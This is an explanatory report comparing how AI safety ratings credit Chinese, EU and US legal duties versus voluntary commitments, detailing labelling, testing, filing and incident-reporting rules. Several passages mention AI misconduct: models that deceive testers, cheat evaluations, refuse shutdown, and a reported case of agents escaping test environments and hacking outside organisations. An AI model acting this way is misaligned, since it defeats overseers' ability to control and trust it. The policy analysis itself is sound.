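# Crediting legal safety duties and voluntary commitments when rating AI developers in different countries

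## Why the source of a safety practice matters to a rating

A safety rating is a published score or grade that an outside body gives an AI developer for its safety practice. The rater divides that practice into indicators, such as whether the company reports serious incidents or lets outside experts test a model before release, then gathers evidence on each one and combines the results. Developers in the same rating are often subject to different laws, so the same practice can be voluntary for one company and a legal duty for another. A legal duty is something a company must do under a law or regulation in force, with a penalty for failing.

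Labels on AI-generated content raise the question of whether developers should score the same for a practice the law requires as for one they adopt voluntarily. Chinese law has required these labels since 1 September 2025. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that four government agencies jointly issued the regulation, which requires both a visible label and a hidden one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are therefore complying with the law when they label a synthetic image. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine developers on 37 indicators, reports that Google DeepMind marks text and images with SynthID, a watermark designed by Google. Google DeepMind was already doing so before any comparable duty applied in the European Union.

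Someone who only wants to know whether a picture is synthetic doesn't need to know why the developer labels it. But the reason matters to someone predicting how the developer will handle a risk that no law covers, because a voluntary practice is evidence about the company, while a compulsory one is mostly evidence about its regulator. Someone who wants the label to still be there next year might prefer a compulsory one, since a company can drop a voluntary one.

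Whether a practice is legally required can also depend on when a system was launched. *You talkin' to me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market from that day on, while systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), points out that the duty covers American companies whose outputs reach users in the EU. So a Google system launched in Europe in September 2026 carries its watermark under a legal duty, while an older one carries the same watermark by choice until December.

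### What the scores measure and who uses them

Some indicators measure how well a safeguard works, regardless of whether a law required it. For example, Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, attacks models and counts how often the attacks succeed. In its tests of hidden malicious instructions, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

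The source of a practice matters when a rater scores conduct or disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores only what companies disclose about their main models. The average in its 2025 edition was 40 points out of 100, as Exame reported in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), and companies that had signed the EU's code of practice under the AI Act tended to score slightly higher. The law could have raised their scores, or more open companies could equally have been readier to sign. A rater can't tell which from a difference in averages.

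Buyers use such scores to question suppliers. Exame gives the example of a law firm that summarises contracts with an AI tool and needs to know how the supplier stores the documents. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, describes a company that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". A buyer cares about the practice itself, and about its origin only so far as that affects whether the practice will last. An investor cares about much the same things but also about liability, since a missing label may bring a fine in one market and no penalty in another.

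Before writing a new rule, regulators and legislators want to know what companies do without one, and a score that combines required and voluntary practices hides this. Companies use ratings too. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute set out to strengthen incentives for responsible development, and it gives each company a list of improvements. But a point that every company in a country receives because a statute exists gives none of them a reason to improve.

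### Forms of obligation, from strongest to weakest

What a company stands to lose by failing depends on the form of the obligation. In descending order of legal force:

1. A statute or regulation, such as China's labelling rules. A company that breaks it faces a penalty. Under China's binding national rules as a whole, the Future of Life Institute lists fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of licences.
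2. A recommended standard, a Chinese national standard that is not binding in itself but that regulators use to judge compliance with binding rules. An example is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services.
3. A code of practice, in the EU a document that a provider of general-purpose AI models may sign to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.
4. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and no regulator enforces, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments).
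5. A company's own safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a developer's document on which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Severe risks here are large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

Raters are most likely to make mistakes in the middle of this list, where they may treat a recommended standard as voluntary because it carries no penalty of its own. The Future of Life Institute explains that Chinese regulators refer to one such standard, GB/T 45654-2025, when they judge whether a provider has met its duties under the binding rules on generative AI, so a company that ignores it risks failing under the regulation. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and plain "GB" marks a mandatory one. Inside Privacy's *China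 releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) identifies GB 45438-2025, the standard that came with the labelling rules, as mandatory, so it belongs at the top of the list beside the regulation it accompanies.

Companies can choose whether to sign a code of practice, but the duties behind it are binding. For example, the EU has a separate voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes as setting out practical steps for meeting obligations that apply anyway. According to Faegre Drinker, the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and a company that fails in the underlying duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A rater who gives points for signing is therefore rewarding a developer's choice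 of how to comply, and a developer that doesn't sign may fulfil the same duty by other means.

The weakness of voluntary commitments, at the bottom of the list, is that they may not last. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), read the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. A developer can rewrite its own framework alone, whereas the EU had to pass legislation in public to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and that change affected every company at once.

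A rule can influence a company's behaviour without having legal force. Chinese authorities often publish rules and standards in draft, and although a draft cannot support any sanction, companies may adjust to it early to keep the regulator's goodwill. The Future of Life Institute says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or to follow drafts not yet in force, which are common in China. A rater can use the ranking above to see what can happen to a company that breaks a rule or commitment, but not to judge how likely the company is to break it.

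A safety practice can have more than one source. Five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of that work they did out of conviction and how much to prepare for the law.

### Duty, compliance and practice beyond the duty

Raters can give a company a point for labelling because the law requires labelling, because the company complies, or because the company does more than the law requires. Each reason needs its own evidence, but raters often don't distinguish between them when scoring.

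A rater can establish the duty by reading the law, without looking at the company. For example, Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) obliges providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The mandatory standard requires the label to contain a tag marking the file as AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and an identifying number for the content, with matching details for whoever distributes it.

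To check compliance, the rater generates text, images, audio and video, downloads the files, looks for the visible label wherever the content could mislead people, and inspects the metadata. One missing visible label does not prove a breach, because Article 9 of the Measures allows a provider to supply content without one to a user who asks for it, as long as the user agreement makes clear that the user takes on the labelling duty. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months.

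The part of a scored practice that the law already requires of the company is its legal floor. A Chinese expert commentary in Huanqiu's *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* uses nearly the same image for the labelling rules, and it names comparable laws in the EU, California and South Korea, so this particular floor is rising in several places. What lies above it in China is fairly clear. The standard requires the hidden label in the metadata but leaves optional a mark inside the content itself, and the difference is practical, because metadata comes off easily. OpenAI attaches origin metadata to ChatGPT images, and users can strip it by accident or on purpose. SynthID works inside the content. For text, it steers the model's choice among tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds sentences, so that the choices form a pattern a detector can find. A Chinese developer that built in such a mark would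 be going beyond its duty, and so would one that gave the public a detection tool. (Google's own detector is open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, through a waiting list.)

The watermarking indicator in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives the same "Yes" for different kinds of evidence. For Google DeepMind, the evidence is a description of SynthID. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it is the national labelling standard, with a remark that the government has acted against companies that broke the rules. This is good evidence that the three developers have a duty to label, but weak evidence that they comply. The remark about enforcement is slight evidence against compliance, since it means that some companies broke the rules. The three developers may well label everything they should. Google's entry isn't independently tested either, because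 the institute takes companies' official reports as truthful, but it does describe something the company built.

Giving a developer credit because the law requires a practice matters most when the developer doesn't follow that practice. Suppose two developers label none of their AI-generated content, and only one of them is legally required to. A rater who gives credit for the legal duty itself would rank the developer that broke the law higher. A rater who gives no credit for any practice covered by law makes the opposite error, because a Chinese developer would then get nothing for an embedded watermark that goes well beyond the legal minimum.

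### Evidence in public documents and in regulators' files

Developers in different countries show evidence of their safety practices to different audiences. American developers publish much of theirs in documents such as system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. Chinese developers give much of theirs to the internet regulator, in submissions that outsiders don't normally see. They register algorithms and services with the regulator (a step known as filing) and submit security assessments to it. Article 12 of the labelling Measures also requires providers to supply labelling materials in those procedures.

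A rating based on public documents tends to favour companies from places where publishing is customary. The Future of Life Institute gave this warning with its 2025 grades, noting that self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese developers have less need of self-governance where regulation already exists. In 2026 it acknowledged more broadly that raters using only public evidence struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

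A rater can perhaps give considerable weight to what a developer may have filed with regulators on labelling, since the rules demand specific material, but probably not much to what it may have filed on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute found no national standard and no binding national regulation in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models, so there is little reason to assume that a filing contains tests for them. Neither an empty entry in a score sheet nor an unseen filing proves whether a developer has been careful.

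A company's home country is only a rough guide to its openness and duties. Z.ai answered the institute's 2026 survey, while the American developer xAI and the French developer Mistral did not. Mistral also came last overall, although its home market has some of the strictest AI law in the world. Duties such as the EU's marking rule depend on where a company offers its system, so developers from three continents can have the same duty in the EU even if their duties at home differ. The useful unit for a rater is therefore a particular practice, for a particular system, in a given market on a given date.

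To score developers across these borders, a rater first has to establish what Chinese rules require of a model developer, and then what the European Union and the American states require. The rater next compares the Seoul commitments clause by clause with the AI Safety Commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, because similar titles can cover different undertakings. The rater then checks whether each company met its legal duties and kept its promises, and looks at how published ratings have handled legal duties so far. Only then is it worth weighing the arguments for full, partial or no credit, choosing a scoring rule, testing it on real cases, and deciding how much of the resulting ranking the evidence can support.

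## What Chinese rules require of a model developer

China has no comprehensive AI law, so a developer that trains a model and launches it as a chatbot must follow several separate instruments. The main one is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. It states duties in general terms, and a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies numbers for many of them. Nearly all of these duties concern the content of a model's answers and the data behind them, and very few concern what a highly capable model could help someone do or might do unprompted.

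### Who has to comply

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures therefore don't cover a model used in internal research, a tool that only a company's own staff use, or a service that a Chinese developer sells only abroad. They do cover a developer that offers its model through a programming interface, because Article 22 counts it as a provider. If a foreign service reaches mainland users and breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other agencies take technical measures against it. An American developer that doesn't serve the mainland has no minimum legal duties there.

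The Measures contain no provision on publishing a model's weights. DeepSeek is a provider because it runs a public chatbot, and its duties apply to that service. When someone in another country downloads the weights and runs a copy, the Chinese duties don't apply to that copy. A rater who credits a Chinese developer for a legally required safety test should note which product the developer tested.

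Research exempt from the Interim Measures may still need an ethics review. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. The draft required committees only where conditions permitted, but the final version drops that qualification, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. The measures may give a rater a legal minimum for internal governance, but it is hard to tell how demanding the reviews will be until two Chinese institutes write their planned supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures.

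### Training data and model training

Articles 7 and 8 of the Interim Measures require lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property, a lawful basis such as consent for using personal information, and clear rules for the workers who annotate data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), published as standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the detailed requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025. Secondary reports disagree on the standard's number, perhaps because two companion standards have similar numbers, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on data annotation.

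The provider must sample a source, such as a website, before collecting data from it, and must not collect the data if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the provider samples the data again, applies the same limit, and filters all the data that remains. At least one reviewer must approve every annotated example used to teach a model to answer safely.

During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. It must also audit its code regularly, check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. These last duties overlap with what raters look for under information security, but the standard does not specifically require the developer to protect a model's weights from theft.

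### The safety test

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter most in services such as medical information. The provider builds banks of test questions around these risks and draws random samples from the banks.

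| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | (no bank) | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | (no bank) | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of every listed risk |
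| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 2,000-question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider decides how to spread the rest. The provider must update the banks at least monthly. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for screening content and update it weekly.

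The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and ethnic groups, and also gender, age and health. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

A 90% pass rate allows up to 100 of 1,000 sampled answers to contain a listed risk. This is less lenient than it may seem, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, and filters around the finished chatbot may catch some of the failing answers. The larger weakness is that each provider writes its own questions. Two developers that both report 95% may have used tests of very different difficulty, so a rater couldn't rank them by their results, even if both results were available.

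The figures in the standard also differ in legal weight. The main text contains the 90% pass rate for answers and the 5% limit on data sources, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks and samples appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), had included these in its main text. That document came from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, which works under the internet regulator's guidance.

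### Security assessment and filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and make a filing. A general chatbot open to everyone is the obvious example.

Under TC260's 2024 document, the provider could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each provision, it recorded whether the service conformed, didn't conform, or fell outside the provision, and attached evidence. At least three people signed an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the overall assessment, and the head of its legal part. A provider that failed a provision could show that another measure had the same effect or describe its plan to meet the requirement. The provider submitted the report when it filed.

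The 2025 standard leaves out the rules on who tests and who signs. It is stricter about results, because an item passes only if the provider achieves every expected result except a few optional ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the tougher measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China.

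Two procedures are called filing. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms introduced algorithm filing, and the rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media), in force since January 2023, extended it. The provider enters details of the algorithm in an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing of generative AI services developed under the Interim Measures and is more demanding. In practice, the provider applies through the regulator's provincial office before launch and submits its security assessment. The provincial office reviews the application first, then the national office. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing, without specifying an office or a deadline, which may be why accounts of the system often merge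 the two procedures.

A filing shows that the provider went through a procedure with a regulator, but not that an independent expert tested the model. It therefore shouldn't earn a point on an indicator for external testing unless the company can name the outside tester. It is better evidence that the company tests its models at all, at least for the listed content risks.

The regulator publishes lists of filed algorithms and services with the names of their providers, but not the assessments. Under Article 19, inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, annotation rules and algorithms, and they must keep any commercial secrets confidential. The provider must tell the public whom the service suits and for what uses. It must also tell users about the service's limitations and the personal information it collects, and summarize for them the models and algorithms behind it.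 Publishing information on the underlying foundation model is optional. A Chinese developer can therefore meet all these duties without publishing any test results.

### Duties after launch

Once the service is running, the 2025 labelling rules and their mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, require the provider to label the content the service generates. Article 12 of the Interim Measures already required labels on images and video. The GB/T 45654-2025 assessment also covers labelling, so a provider that fails to label images properly fails the whole item on output safety.

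The provider must monitor the service for attacks and reassess safety after each important update. It must also run a complaints channel and give users an easy way to keep their inputs out of training, for example one that takes no more than four clicks. These legal and quasi-legal requirements are fairly precise for privacy indicators, and a rater can check the opt-out by using the product.

Article 14 contains the duty to report incidents, and it has two triggers:

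- If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities.
- If it discovers that a user is engaging in illegal activity through the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records, and report.

A user who seeks help with a chemical weapon would trigger the second duty once the provider noticed. But the duty wouldn't clearly cover a model that deceived its testers or escaped from a test environment, because neither event has to involve illegal content or an illegal act by a user. Article 14 also sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require the provider to tell the public. Guidelines on AI emergency response from a Chinese standards body add some procedures, but AI Safety in China reports that they mention the risks of the most advanced models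 only briefly. On an indicator for reporting serious incidents, a Chinese provider therefore has a legal duty that covers illegal content and misuse, but probably not loss of control.

Services that imitate a companion have had further duties since 15 July 2026, under rules that the internet regulator and four other agencies issued on 10 April. The rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. They must get a parent's consent for users under 14 and provide separate modes for different age groups. When a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, although AI Safety in China notes that the agencies dropped an earlier requirement for a human to take over the conversation.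 A developer whose only product is a general assistant is probably outside these rules, so a rater should check the product before assuming that any protection of children is compulsory.

Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added a clause on AI. Although a statute ranks above the other instruments here, the clause gives a rater nothing to credit, because AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it.

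The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. A company that skips a safety test therefore does not automatically face the maximum fine under China's binding rules. Besides fines and suspension, the Future of Life Institute lists removal from app stores, lawsuits by users and, in the worst cases, imprisonment as possible consequences. For a popular chatbot, suspension or removal from app stores may well be a bigger threat than a fine.

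### The gap on severe risks

The text of GB/T 45654-2025 supports the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 finding that China has no binding national rule and no national standard explicitly on severe risks. The 31 risks listed in the standard do not include help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. A provider could place a question about making a toxin under "endangering national security" or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard doesn't require this. A refusal is also weak evidence about severe risk, because it doesn't measure how much the model could help a determined user who gets around it.

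In chapter 4 of the standard's 2024 predecessor, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that AI could be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Providers didn't have to report on that clause, because the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. The 2025 standard omits the clause.

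TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework names loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, and calls on developers to test regularly whether their models could escape control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the framework. It is still guidance, so developers are not required to follow it.

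A draft recommended standard from Shanghai is more specific about testing. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement as potential high-risk capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the draft's evaluation clause covers only cyberattacks: malicious code, phishing emails, password cracking, exploiting vulnerabilities and manipulating people. The evaluator would appoint a committee, set the scope, run the tests and write a report analysing false positives and false negatives. Even if Shanghai adopts the draft, it might not apply to the developers that raters usually score, since Z.ai is in Beijing and DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Zhejiang. A Shenzhen regulation that requires advance assessment of high-risk applications has the same geographical limit, and it doesn't specify which risks to assess.

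The newest document, version 3.0 of TC260's framework, came out after the July index. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 and prepared it under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than humans can foresee or control. The document includes guidelines for developing models and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, the framework also has five grades of risk and discusses models that cheated evaluations or refused to shut down. For agents, the framework calls for a unique identity, the fewest permissions possible and human approval of high-risk operations.

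Version 3.0 covers severe risks much more fully, but it doesn't overturn the institute's finding. China's foreign ministry described the new version as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

A binding rule may come first for agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first of its kind in the world. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry also issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Outlook India describes rules that "require" this, but it also calls the document a policy,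 and such policies usually carry no penalty of their own. A rater should look for a penalty clause before treating the policy as a legal duty.

Further standards are likely. AI Safety in China reports that TC260 has set up an AI safety working group. In a study of agents, TC260 also proposed eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. By 29 October 2026, the newsletter's headlines included new AI export controls and more expert drafts of an AI law. Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, and an expert draft has no legal force, so neither creates a duty to test for severe risks. Anyone scoring companies after that date should first check whether the agent standard has taken effect.

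No binding Chinese rule yet sets an explicit minimum for indicators on dangerous-capability testing. If a Chinese developer tests whether its model could help with biological weapons, perhaps to keep the Chinese commitments of December 2024, it is doing more than the law requires, and a rater has no reason to discount the work.

### How non-binding documents affect companies

GB/T 45654-2025 gives companies a method for the assessment that Article 17 requires. A provider may use another method, but it must then persuade a regulator who uses the standard as a reference that the method is adequate.

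Its history also shows why a company might follow a document before it becomes a standard. TC260 published the technical document in February 2024, a draft standard followed in May 2024, and the final version took effect in November 2025. A developer that adopted the first version had about 20 months to prepare, and the final version kept nearly all of its test figures. The State Administration for Market Regulation also lists the developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Baidu and MiniMax among the organisations that drafted the standard.

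Companies also have a financial reason to follow official policy. The Future of Life Institute explains that those that do may find it easier to obtain subsidies, tax incentives, places in pilot projects and government contracts. Under local AI regulations, companies that don't can lose subsidies, computing vouchers or access to datasets.

A rater can't infer that a company has acted just because it faces these pressures. The standard left out the 2024 document's clause on self-replication and weapons, so a developer that waited to see whether the clause would become binding lost nothing. The recommendations in Framework 3.0 might never become binding either. A rater can use them as a list of practices to look for, and give credit when the company shows that it follows them.

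### Chinese rules and the indicators they bear on

| Rule | Legal force | What it makes a developer do | Common indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 17 | Binding | Assess security and file, for public services that can influence opinion | Internal safety testing, for content risks only |
| Interim Measures, Article 14 | Binding | Stop, remove and report illegal content; act on and report illegal use | Reporting of serious incidents |
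| Algorithm provisions (2022) and deep synthesis provisions (2023) | Binding | Register details of the algorithm with the internet regulator | Disclosure to government |
| Labelling Measures and GB 45438-2025 | Binding | Add visible and hidden labels to generated content | Watermarking |
| Rules on human-like services (2026) | Binding | Protect minors and respond to users in crisis, for companion services only | Child safety and user wellbeing |
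| Ethics review measures (2026) | Binding, with details still to come | Set up a committee that reviews projects before they proceed | Internal governance |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause (2025) | Binding | Nothing new | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but regulators use it to judge compliance | Test data, answers and refusals against 31 risks; offer an opt-out from training | Content safety and privacy |
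| Governance Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing; TC260 recommends regular safety testing and controls on agents | Dangerous-capability testing |
| Shanghai draft standard | Draft | Nothing yet; it would add tests for help with cyberattacks | Dangerous-capability testing |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting; mandatory once in force | Nothing yet | Safeguards against loss of control |

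## What the European Union and American states require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test for severe risks and reduce them. China has no binding rule that explicitly addresses such risks. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A company owes most of its European duties to a regulator, which keeps the documents confidential, while the two American laws require it to publish more. Raters who rely on public documents can therefore check compliance more easily in California than in the EU.

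### Which models and developers the AI Act covers

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. Alibaba therefore has the same duties as Google for a comparable model that it offers in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before launch, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model's weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market. A Chinese developer that only releases weights may therefore have duties in the EU for a model that its own regulator's rules don't cover.

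The Act sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers have extra duties for a smaller group of models, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

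A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of where a model falls. It multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six:

- 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below the systemic-risk threshold.
- 200 billion parameters and the same data give 1.8 × 10^25, above it.

A rater can make this estimate only if the developer publishes both numbers. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation than the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing a model in the upper group.

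These duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a rater should note a model's launch date as well as its size.

### Duties on every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or national authorities on request.
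- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Only the last of these requires the provider to publish anything, so it is the only one a rater can check without the company's help. The template also makes the summaries fairly easy to compare.

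Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which matters for the Chinese developers that release their strongest models openly.

### Duties on models with systemic risk

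Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most advanced models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Chinese standard has no specific counterpart to this last duty.

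The risks include most of those that safety ratings focus on. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list includes cyberattacks, models escaping human control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. A developer that tests whether a systemic-risk model can help with biological weapons before selling it in Europe is therefore doing what the law already requires in general terms. The article doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass rate, so a rater can still distinguish a thorough evaluation from a superficial one.

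The law is less clear on whether developers must use outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that providers of very capable models must use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention external experts. The expectation comes mainly from the code of practice, which allows exceptions. A rater should probably treat outside evaluation as a regulator's expectation with a weaker legal basis than evaluation itself.

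It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in development. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from development. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Based on the wording alone, the case for coverage seems stronger when the escaped model is already on sale or is a version of one that is. A rater shouldn't assume that European law sets a minimum for how a company handles a model it has never released.

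### What the code of practice asks for

Providers can use the code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55.

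The safety chapter turns the article's general duties into a procedure:

1. The company writes a framework that defines levels of risk, says what would trigger further evaluation, and describes the safeguards for each level. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. It evaluates each model for the chapter's four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and for any others it identifies. Independent outside evaluators take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
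3. It sends the AI Office a model report before launch, with the results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable.
4. It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. An initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

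The chapter asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A signatory can therefore follow the code closely while publishing little. Article 78 of the Act also requires the authorities to keep providers' trade secrets and other material confidential. Raters who worry about unseen filings in China have a similar problem in the EU, although the European documents are much more likely to contain tests for severe risks.

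### What signing changes

The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

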